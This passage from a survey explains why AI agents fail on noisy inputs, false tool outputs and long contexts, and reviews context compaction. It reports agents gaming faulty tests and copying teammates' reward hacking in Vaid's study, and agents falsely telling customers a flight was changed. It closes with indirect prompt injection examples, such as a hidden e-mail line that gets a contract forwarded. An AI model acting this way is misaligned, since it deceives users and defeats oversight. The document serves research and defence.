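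The abstract also states that distractors can cause "emergent misalignment" without any hostile intent. As evidence that random text does this, the paper cites two drops in score on a multiple-choice test of social bias, from 94.0 to 60.5 and from 93.0 to 33.7. Its results table lists both drops under hard negatives, so neither is evidence about random text. A model can also score lower on such a test because it is confused, without any change in its values.

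### Noise from users and noise from tools

NoisyBench adds its distractors before the agent starts. In practice, noise also arrives during a task, in the user's messages and the tools' outputs. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts records of real user-agent interactions into five kinds of user noise and five kinds of tool noise. The examples in the table apply these categories to the calendar task.

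| Source | Kind of noise | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguous instruction | "Put the deadline in", when there are two contracts |
| User | Inconsistent instructions | The user asks for the signing date, then speaks as if the request had been for the payment date |
| User | Redundant information | The request includes an account of the user's weekend |
| User | Topic drift | Halfway through, the user starts planning a lunch |
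| User | Boundary probing | The user asks whether the other party will really sign |
| Tool | Execution failure | The mail server returns an error |
| Tool | Incomplete response | An e-mail breaks off before the date |
| Tool | Erroneous output | The mail tool returns the wrong date |
| Tool | Misleading signal | The search tool marks the old thread as the best match |
| Tool | Redundant information | Every e-mail comes with pages of technical headers |

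A language model then wrote the noise itself. Wang and colleagues kept this generator $G$ fixed and searched for the instructions $\theta$ that made its noise do the most damage to a strong reference agent:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \text{damage}\bigl(A_{\text{ref}},\, G(x;\theta)\bigr) \quad \text{provided the task stays solvable}$$

Here $x$ is the original user message or tool output. The same final instructions were used for every model tested, so that all faced noise of the same kind and difficulty. This procedure blurs the line between noise and attack, because the categories come from ordinary mishaps but the search selects the wording that hurts performance most, as an attacker would.

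They also proposed a strict rule for success, under which a correct result counts only if every step on the way to it was valid:

$$\text{success} = [\text{final result correct}] \times \prod_{i=1}^{T} [\text{step } i \text{ valid}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rule excludes lucky successes, but it can also penalise agents that correct their own mistakes. An assistant that entered 14 March, then found the lawyer's message and changed the entry to 28 March, would score zero if a judge counted the first entry as an invalid step. The main results are average success rates over four attempts at each task, and it is unclear whether they apply the rule.

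Wang and colleagues tested 24 models, most of them from 2025. One of their test sets was τ²-bench, in which an agent handles airline and retail requests from a simulated customer. The table shows some of the success rates, with relative losses in brackets. All the models shown except GPT-4.1 reasoned at length before acting.

| Model | Clean | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.87 | 0.56 (36%) | 0.78 (10%) |
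| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.61 (25%) | 0.72 (11%) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.57 (22%) | 0.65 (11%) |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.57 (19%) | 0.68 (3%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 (46%) | 0.50 (11%) |

Across all the models, tool noise lowered τ²-bench scores by about 35% relative to clean inputs, and user noise lowered them by about 11%. Wang and colleagues explain the gap by saying that a model can often work out what a clumsy request means because it has seen so much language, but it has no other way to learn what is in a customer's booking if the booking system fails. The results for individual kinds of noise mostly fit this explanation. On delivery tasks from another test set, GPT-5.2's score fell from 62.1% to 28.7% when tool calls failed, but only to 60.2% when tools returned a lot of useless text.

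Some of the more detailed results look unreliable. On airline tasks, all sixteen models in the breakdown have exactly the same score under boundary probing as on clean input, which is very unlikely if the noise changed what the agents read. On delivery tasks, user noise often raised scores. For example, o3's score rose from 39% on clean input to 56% when users added irrelevant information. Wang and colleagues used only a quarter of the tasks in these test sets, so chance may explain part of these gains, or the rewritten requests may have contained helpful hints. The gap between tool noise and user noise on τ²-bench is more reliable because it appears in every model.

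### Why false tool outputs mislead agents

In NoisyBench, giving models tools raised their scores on clean input and lowered them on noisy input. Tools help when their output is sound, because they supply facts the model lacks or calculations it might get wrong. When the context is noisy, an agent can choose its tool calls based on a distractor, and *Lost in the Noise* reports that agents then trust the results too much. An early mistake is more likely to spread as the agent makes more calls.

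Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured this trust directly. They gave 14 models a web search tool, a second AI agent that summarised documents, or a program that ran code, and altered the part of each output that contained the answer. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false content reached the final answer. The override rate is the same share, counting only questions the model answered correctly without the tool.

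| Tool | Average adoption rate | Average override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summarising agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These figures are for plausible errors, such as search results that name Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. Absurd errors had less effect, but when the search results gave the chancellor's name as "11" or made a similar substitution, the models still repeated it 12.6% of the time. The search results always supported the same false answer, so searching again was unlikely to expose it. Ordinary search results often disagree, which gives an agent a better chance of catching an error. Even so, the override rates are hard to excuse. All 14 models knew without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to a monkey, Albert II, after reading the altered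 results.

Stronger models had the same weakness. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half of the plausible errors, with override rates between 33% and 40%.

In runs where two Qwen models passed on a false result from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and contained the correct value 64% to 73% of the time. Yet across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained a false output warned the user. Six models adopted 40.2% of the false results when the code tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the same results appeared as information from the user. How the results were labeled may not be the only cause of this difference, because the two conditions also differed in whether the model could call the tool itself.

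An agent that repeats a false tool output may have ignored evidence against it or may never have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases using four kinds of planted fault in airline and retail tasks. In one, the agent asked the booking system to change a flight, and the system reported success but changed nothing. The agent could find this out by rereading the booking. In 101 of 141 runs, it relied on the false report, for example by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. In 57 of those 101 runs, it never saw the unchanged booking, and in 27 it saw it only after relying on the report. In the remaining 17, it saw the unchanged booking before relying on the report.

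Most of those failures therefore occurred because the agent did not check the booking. Agents differed greatly in how often they checked. GPT-5.6-luna reread the booking first in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in none of its 30. When He and colleagues removed an interface cue that prompted agents to reread the booking, the number of runs that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

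Agents can miss an error even when they have the evidence to detect it. In another test, He et al. changed the date of a return flight to before the outbound flight and left both dates visible in the same tool output. The agents accepted the impossible date in all 149 runs.

### Whether longer reasoning makes noise worse

*Lost in the Noise* reports that models did worse under noise when they used more computation on reasoning. The more similar a distractor was to the question, the longer the models reasoned and the fewer answers they got right. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so the extra reasoning seems to come from the similarity. For example, a model given a sum about a cat and a dog, followed by an irrelevant probability that the animals have certain weights, may try to fit the probability into the sum. In a separate analysis, one small Qwen model attended far more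 to distractors in the problems it got wrong.

This evidence does not establish that longer reasoning causes the errors, because a confusing distractor could both lengthen the reasoning and lead to a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues make a similar claim, that reasoning models tend to treat noise as a clue and build elaborate explanations around it. They found that reasoning models were less robust than other models in most of the settings they tested.

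A better test compares versions of the same model with and without extended reasoning, and in those comparisons reasoning mostly helps. Wang and colleagues report results for eight such pairs. Under tool noise on τ²-bench, six of the eight lost a smaller share of their score with reasoning, and the two exceptions were both Gemini models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost 32% of its score without extended reasoning and 22% with it. The pattern was weaker on their other test sets. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning also helped in two sizes of Qwen3. The standard version of the larger model adopted 75.7% of plausible false search results, compared with 57.7% for the reasoning version. For false results from the code tool, the rates were 37.9% and 19.2%.

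Both sets of findings can be true. Extended reasoning may help a model overall by letting it compare sources, while an unusually long chain of reasoning is a sign that a particular distractor has misled it. The comparison of versions is more useful to someone who runs an agent, because it corresponds to a setting they can change.

### Why clean scores predict robustness poorly

On τ²-bench, Qwen3-Max had the best clean score but fell behind GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and o3 under tool noise. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) found larger reversals among newer models. The study altered one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedures for the job, the context carried over from earlier work, or the description of the tools. It altered each by removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant or inserting an error, for twelve kinds of noise in all. Ten models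 were tested on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, whose tasks span several software applications. The table gives scores for six of the models, with a general capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Capability index | APEX-Agents, clean to noisy | Toolathlon, clean to noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 to 68.2 (−16%) | 32.0 to 28.3 (−12%) |
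| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 to 80.6 (−6%) | 34.0 to 29.7 (−13%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 to 39.0 (−3%) | 32.0 to 23.0 (−28%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 to 36.4 (−43%) | 12.0 to 7.1 (−41%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 to 80.3 (−4%) | 32.0 to 24.1 (−25%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 to 47.0 (−47%) | 28.0 to 21.4 (−24%) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score of all ten models on clean inputs in APEX-Agents, but lost almost half of it when the inputs were noisy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is one point higher on the capability index, lost 4%. More capable models tended to lose less, but the correlation was weak and, with only ten models, could be due to chance. The top three models on the index lost less than half as much as the rest on average.

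One reason for the weak link is that an agent can score very well on a clean test without ever checking its inputs. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed under noise after succeeding on the clean version. In 27 of them, its reasoning never mentioned that a value or conclusion might be wrong. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was accepting a corrupted value and carrying it into the result.

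Robustness also does not appear to be a single trait. The ten models' rankings on the two test sets were almost unrelated, and different kinds of noise did the most harm in each. On Toolathlon, agents lost by far the most when the user's request left out information that they could get only by asking. On APEX-Agents, the losses were more even across types of noise, though errors in the written procedures did slightly more harm than the rest. Wang and colleagues' explanation fits both the Toolathlon result and the seemingly contradictory finding that user noise does less harm than tool noise, because a model can understand awkward wording but cannot guess a fact that the user left out.

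Part of the scatter is probably measurement error. Each model attempted each version of a task only once, and Qwen3.8-Max's clean score of 12% on Toolathlon is just three tasks solved out of 25. One more or one fewer would change its relative loss considerably. The contrast between the two DeepSeek models on APEX-Agents is too large to attribute to measurement error.

Noise can also make agents use more tokens even when they succeed, which success rates don't measure. Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average in its successful runs under noise than in its successful clean runs. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs caused the increase.

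AgentPerturb, published in October 2026, tests some of the most recent models in any of these benchmarks, including DeepSeek versions dated 31 July and 13 August 2026. None of the benchmarks covers GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and those models' higher general scores are a poor predictor of how they would do.

### Whether synthetic noise resembles real noise

All these benchmarks use artificial noise, and the kinds they choose affect the size of the losses. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) links each of its 22 kinds of noise to a bug report from a real software project or to a published study. In one report, an agent copied a user's typing error into the name of a tool and the program crashed. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name and the agent software froze. Across 21 models, nearly all of them small, typing errors and rewording reduced accuracy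 by less than 5%. Temporary failures such as timeouts reduced it by about 30%, and misleading tool names or descriptions by about 40%.

A bug report establishes that a problem has occurred, but it does not reveal how often it occurs. In the noisy condition of these tests every task contains noise, whereas a deployed agent meets it only some of the time. If a fraction $f$ of tasks contains noise, the expected score is

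$$(1-f)\,C + f\,P$$

If one task in ten has tool noise, GPT-5.2's expected score on τ²-bench is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.61 = 0.79, a loss of only two points. None of the benchmarks measures $f$, the share of tasks with noise, in real use, so their results show how much noise lowers performance on the tasks where it occurs, but not how much it lowers performance overall in ordinary use.

Language models write much of the noise, so its wording may also be unrealistic. Zhou and colleagues had to use an older model to produce typos because stronger models tended to silently correct them or refuse. AgentNoiseBench searches for the most damaging wording, which probably makes its noise harsher than ordinary errors.

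The tests may also be too easy in other ways. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on tasks that required a single tool call. Its simulated tools always return the same output for the same input, which makes the results repeatable but removes much of the unpredictability of live services. As in Wang and colleagues' tests, altered tool outputs hurt performance most. *ToolRobustBench* also combined different kinds of noise, and the results could not be predicted from the effect of each kind alone. Xu and colleagues changed only one input at a time, but a real inbox can contain a vague request, a truncated e-mail and an outdated date all at once.

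## How long tasks fill the context with errors, and what clearing it does

In the noise benchmarks, misleading text comes from users and tools, but an agent on a long task also produces its own. Its wrong guesses, failed searches and mistaken remarks stay in the trajectory, the full record of the run, and the model rereads them at every later step. Developers therefore clear parts of the context as a task goes on. This helps many agents keep working, but it can also remove facts they later need.

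### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent carries out each step correctly with probability $p$, independently of the other steps. Its chance of completing $t$ steps without a mistake is $p^t$. An agent that is 99% reliable per step therefore has a chance of $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of getting through 100 steps. The number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run falls to $s$ is

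$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Reliability per step | Chance of 100 flawless steps | Steps until the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the formula also gives reason for hope. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a short test, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. In one of their tests, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single answer and be right at least 80% of the time, which under the formula means about one error in 10,000 steps.

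The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. An agent with a 1% error rate per step that caught and corrected nine of every ten errors would get through 100 steps about 90% of the time. The formula also assumes a constant error rate, which is too optimistic because the rate tends to rise during a task.

### How a model's errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied all the knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to carry it out. Five of the seven open models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every turn right through turn 15.

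Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. The growing length of the context or the mistakes in it could explain this. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Three much larger models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still got worse when the history contained errors.

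Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models learn to predict text, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

Self-conditioning raises an agent's error rate only once its context contains a mistake, so it does not change the chance of a flawless run. If the error rate in a 100-step task rose from 1% to 5% after a mistake at step 20, the agent would make about four more mistakes in the remaining 80 steps, compared with 0.8 at the original rate.

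When Qwen3 models used extended reasoning, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to solve tasks, not just to continue text. Another is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they worked out each turn from scratch.

Telling models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped Gemma 3 12B. That works in this task because the latest total contains all the information needed for the next turn, which is rarely true of real work.

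Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are weaker evidence than the experiment with rewritten histories, because an agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it.

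### Conversations that reveal a task in pieces

When a user explains a task a little at a time, the model has many chances to commit to an answer too early. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting drop in performance. They used 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, which covered writing code, database queries, tool calls, table captions and summaries, and solving maths problems. They split each instruction into pieces, and a second language model, playing the user, revealed at most one piece per message. For example, a problem about making 60 snowballs became five messages, and the first asked only how long it would take before a boy was ready for his snowball fight.

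Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, so a control condition gave the model all the pieces in one message. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores in the control condition were 95% of those with the original instruction. When the pieces arrived one by one, scores fell by 39% on average. The loss could be much larger on tool calls, the task closest to an agent's work. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 with the original instruction, 98.1 with the pieces in one message and 36.3 with the pieces one by one.

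Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, which they call its aptitude, with its 10th-percentile score. Aptitude fell by 16%, while the gap between the two scores grew by 112%, to about 50 points. Removing the randomness from GPT-4o's choice of words reduced its gap to 2.8 points when it received the full instruction, but the gap was still about 30 points in conversations.

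Laban and colleagues trace the failures to several behaviors. The models proposed full answers before they had the necessary facts and filled the gaps with assumptions. They then built on those answers even after the user had supplied the missing facts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and their long replies added more assumptions to the context.

In a further test, the simulated user ended each conversation by repeating every piece of the instruction in a single message. This raised GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces in one message with no conversation before it. The remaining gap of 14 points most likely comes from the earlier exchange, including the model's own premature answers. For a user, it may be better to start a new conversation with the full request than to keep correcting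 the old one.

The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others, although reasoning had removed self-conditioning in the adding task. This may be because a model that is adding can ignore its earlier totals and add up the numbers again. In a conversation about an unfinished request, its earlier answers mix the user's requirements with its own guesses, and it has to tell them apart. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the simulated users were more orderly than real ones, so the loss may differ for newer models and real users.

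### Errors that spread between agents

Agents that work in teams also read each other's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when that output breaks a rule. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Their instructions forbade them to write code aimed at particular test inputs and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

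Seven percent of agents that worked alone cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' latest code, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures are for GPT-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the 17 experiments. Agents also copied their own past behaviour, as in self-conditioning. In one comparison, 72 of 84 agents repeated a cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, and all 84 did when the record presented it as a teammate's.

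Labelling the cheat as wrong gave limited protection. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid offers two explanations. The accepted label may act as permission, which fits the labels' effect on copying. The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why they copy rejected cheats.

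Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. With one cheater and no labels in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

The effect varies by model and problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents working on one problem, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so it is unclear how readily honest mistakes would spread.

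Vaid also tested whether cheating carried over to a new task. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose record had been empty. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes; the rates were then 39% and 32%.

### Search agents that give up early

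In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer hard questions by searching and reading many pages. They tested four open models (GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5) on three benchmarks. BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch required web searches, while BrowseComp-Plus used a fixed collection of documents. Each agent had up to 100 turns and a context window of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens.

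The researchers used a language model to sort the runs by how they ended. An agent could give up, answer while expressing doubts in its reasoning, answer confidently, or run out of turns or context before answering. The language model agreed with human judges on 98.7% of a sample of 300 runs. The table shows the results for 100 BrowseComp questions, which each model attempted five times.

| Model | Correct | Confident but wrong | Uncertain and wrong | Gave up | No answer |
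|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6% | 10.6% | 26.2% | 18.6% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0% | 10.6% | 48.2% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0% | 11.6% | 33.6% | 19.8% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8% | 8.0% | 19.6% | 38.6% | 0% |

All of these runs ended before the agent reached the turn limit or filled the context window. In most of the failures, the agent either gave up or returned an answer it doubted. Xia and colleagues call both outcomes inconclusive search failures, which made up 58.2% of all GLM-4.7 runs.

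Inconclusive failures were also common among the failed runs on questions that the same model usually answered correctly, which suggests that the pattern isn't only due to hard questions causing both long searches and failure. The researchers then had a language model mark each step that showed repeated failure or a lack of progress. Runs with more of these steps were more likely to end inconclusively than other runs of similar length, and so were longer runs when the share of such steps was similar. This suggests that a record of failed attempts makes the model less likely to keep searching, although some of the questions may have been harder.

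Telling the agents to continue barely helped. With up to two such prompts per run, GLM-4.7's rate of inconclusive failures on BrowseComp fell from 58.2% to 57.8%, and Qwen3.5's from 53.4% to 53.0%. The prompts left the failed attempts in the context, so Xia and colleagues tried methods that remove them.

### How compaction, trimming and isolation work

Compaction replaces most of the trajectory with a summary. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, describe a typical version:

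1. The harness waits until the context reaches a set length.
2. It asks the model to summarise its progress, its main findings and possible next steps.
3. It builds a new context from the original task, the summary and the last few interactions, and drops everything else.
4. The agent continues until the context reaches the limit again. The model then summarises the new context, including the previous summary.

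Xia and colleagues tested compacting the context at a set number of tokens, every ten turns, or when a high share of recent steps showed no progress.

Trimming removes old material without summarising it. One version drops every tool output except the latest when the context reaches a set length. Another always keeps the last three turns in full and drops older tool outputs. A combined method does the same, then writes a summary if the context still grows too long.

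Isolation keeps most of the material out of the main context from the start. The main agent hands part of the job to a sub-agent, which has its own context and returns only a short result. In the calendar task, a sub-agent could search the inbox for the contract and report "28 March, from the lawyer's latest e-mail", so the main agent would never read the other thirty-nine e-mails. Xia and colleagues used FoldAgent, a system in which the main agent decides when to call a sub-agent.

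### What clearing gains and what it costs

The next table compares the accuracy of these methods and their number of tool calls per question, both averaged over the three benchmarks. The number of tool calls roughly indicates the resources each method uses.

| Method | Qwen3.5 accuracy | Qwen3.5 tool calls | GLM-4.7 accuracy | GLM-4.7 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clearing | 54.4 | 16 | 51.8 | 20 |
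| Compaction at a set length | 59.3 | 52 | 60.4 | 47 |
| Compaction every ten turns | 60.7 | 35 | 58.2 | 50 |
| Compaction when progress stalls | 59.3 | 35 | 60.3 | 44 |
| Trimming to the last tool output | 60.3 | 27 | 59.5 | 31 |
| Trimming to the last three turns | 60.1 | 31 | 59.9 | 35 |
| Trimming with a summary | 62.9 | 33 | 60.2 | 35 |
| Isolation with sub-agents | 64.9 | 44 | 57.5 | 45 |

Every method raised average accuracy for both models but used about 1.5 to 3.2 times as many tool calls. Isolation was the best of the seven methods for Qwen3.5 and the worst for GLM-4.7. Compaction at a set length scored highest for GLM-4.7, but Xia and colleagues prefer trimming with a summary because it scored only 0.2 points lower with about a quarter fewer tool calls.

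They explain the difference by saying that isolation suits models with stronger agentic ability, because the main agent has to decide what to delegate. GLM-5.0 fits this explanation. It had the highest BrowseComp score without clearing, and isolation raised that score from 44.6% to 60.0%, compared with 54.2% for trimming with a summary. But Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 were only 2.6 points apart without clearing, a small gap to explain such different results. Three models are also too few to establish the rule.

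Clearing the context works mainly by keeping agents searching. When Qwen3.5 compacted its context at 64,000 tokens on BrowseComp, 20.2% of its runs ended inconclusively and 16.0% ran out of turns or context without an answer. At 32,000 tokens, the figures were 2.4% and 38.0%, so with more frequent clearing, agents mostly ran out of turns or context instead of giving up. The average number of tool calls rose from 42 to 58, but accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 46.6%, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

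Some of the gain comes from extra searching, so a fair comparison should allow the uncleared agent more searches too. Xia and colleagues ran it eight times per question, discarded the runs that ended with the agent giving up or expressing doubt, and took the most common answer among the rest. Qwen3.5 then averaged 69.4 across the benchmarks, higher than every method in the table, but the eight runs took about 130 tool calls. With equal numbers of calls, the best clearing method still scored higher on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. On xbench-DeepSearch, where fewer runs had ended inconclusively, repeated runs without clearing did as well or better.

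### What clearing loses

An agent that summarizes its context in the middle of a task has to predict what it will need later, and a weak model may do this badly. Jiang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B, a model about a hundredth the size of the Qwen3.5 that Xia and colleagues used. It answered 49.2% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with a window of 128,000 tokens and no compaction, but only 40.7% with a limit of 32,000 tokens and compaction. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, its score fell from 49.8% to 45.8%.

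*RECAP* trains a model to lose less. The idea is that a good summary should leave the agent's later behaviour unchanged. During training, the method compares the probabilities the model gives to its next tokens after compaction with those it would give if it could still read the full history:

$$D = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{h}, s_i)\ \|\ \pi(\cdot \mid h, s_i)\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is the full history, $\tilde{h}$ is the compacted context, and $s_i$ is the text since the compaction, up to token $i$. The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they are identical. Training rewards summaries that keep $D$ low and also teaches the model to act after a summary as it would have with the full history.

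The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only success on the task.

| Training | Context | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 128,000 tokens, no compaction | 63.8% | 55.5% |
| Task reward only | 32,000 tokens, compaction | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| *RECAP* | 32,000 tokens, compaction | 62.8% | 51.1% |

*RECAP* recovered most of the loss on BrowseComp-Plus and about half of it on SWE-bench Verified, with fewer tool calls than with the task reward alone. Rewarding better summaries without training the later actions gave little benefit, and accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell to 56.7%. However, the method treats the full history as the standard to match. If that history contains a mistake that misleads the agent, a summary that preserves the mistake also preserves the agent's behaviour, and only the task reward discourages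 keeping the mistake.

In the calendar task, an assistant might read the old thread first and write in its summary that the deadline is 14 March. Compaction then removes the thread from the context, and the summary may not include where the date came from or how old it was. When the assistant later reads the lawyer's message, it has two dates and can't compare their sources without reopening the old thread. A second compaction could copy the old date again.

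Neither study counts errors of this kind, but the BrowseComp results from Xia and colleagues give indirect evidence. Without clearing, 11.6% of Qwen3.5's runs ended in a confident wrong answer. The share was about 13% with the three kinds of compaction, 18% to 19% with the three kinds of trimming, and 9.2% with isolation. GLM-4.7 also gave confident wrong answers more often with trimming, up to 13.2% from 8.0%. This may be because trimming removes tool outputs that could expose a mistake. Trimming may also have led the agent to answer in some runs where it would otherwise have given up.

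Clearing does the most damage when a task depends on every detail of its history. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a task from a guessing game, in which an agent has to identify a hidden item, such as a Pokémon character, by asking about its attributes and combining all the replies. The researchers generated long records of these games and asked models questions about them. They also gave Qwen3-30B four kinds of external memory, which store the record outside the context and return only selected parts: ordinary document retrieval, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS.

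The same model without external memory did better at most lengths. MemoryOS was slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens but fell behind as the record grew. Fang and colleagues explain that every reply in the game rules out some candidates, so losing a reply can make the puzzle unsolvable. The memory systems also had trouble with structured tool outputs such as long lists. By contrast, much of a search agent's history consists of dead ends, which may be why clearing it helped. The models in *AgentLongBench* also read records that a program had generated, so the test could not show any benefit from removing a model's own mistakes.

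A model can also fail with the full context available. In records of about 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 answered 68.2% of questions correctly when it had to go through about 500 tokens to collect the evidence, but only 25.3% when it had to go through about 11,400.

An agent can avoid permanent losses by moving old material out of the context and keeping a way to get it back. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, give a simple proof of why this matters. Suppose that a history contains $N$ unrelated blocks of $k$ bits each, that the agent can keep only $B$ bits, and that it later has to reproduce one block chosen at random. Without a way to recover the original text,

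$$P(\text{correct}) \le \frac{B}{Nk} + \frac{1}{k}$$

If a history has 100 blocks of 1,000 bits and the summary has room for 10,000 bits, the chance is at most about 10%, however good the summary. Real histories contain repetition, and some parts are predictably useless, so a summary can do better in practice.

Their system, VISTA, stores the exact text of old blocks in files and leaves a short description and a file path in the context. It also shows the agent each block's size and age and how much room remains. On LOCA-Bench, a set of long office-style tasks, Gemini-3-Flash solved 38 of 75 tasks with VISTA and 17 without it, with no extra training. In the calendar task, the assistant could use such a file path to reopen the old e-mail and check its date. It would still have to decide to reopen it, and the agents tested by He and colleagues often relied on a false report without rereading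 the booking.

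## Why agents obey instructions planted in what they read

Agents that accept false reports without checking them are also vulnerable to people who write misleading text on purpose. In the calendar task, the marketer doesn't need access to the assistant's software, because an assistant that obeys the hidden line forwards the contract using the access its user gave it. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, works only if the assistant opens the e-mail, treats the hidden line as an instruction, would send a contract to a stranger, and has a tool to send it.

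Reading e-mail is part of the assistant's job, so the first condition is already met, and permission limits can remove the last. Most research into why injections work concerns the second. Models sometimes obey the hidden line as if the user had written it, even though it is tagged as tool output and they were trained to follow the instruction hierarchy.

The planted instruction need not look out of place. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario close to the calendar task. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and a marketing e-mail contains an instruction to mark an e-mail about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking e-mails as read is a normal part of the assistant's work, and a user who sees only the summary has no reason to suspect anything.

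### Role probes

According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), models infer who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds. If a planted command reads like a user's message, the model represents it internally as one, regardless of how it is tagged. The paper calls this role confusion.

To measure it, they used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state without changing it. Ordinary conversations would be poor training data for such a probe. A user's message has a user tag and also sounds like a request, so the probe could learn to recognise either. Ye and colleagues separated the two as follows:

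1. They took 1,250 passages of ordinary text, none of them conversations.
2. They wrapped each passage in the tags of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool.
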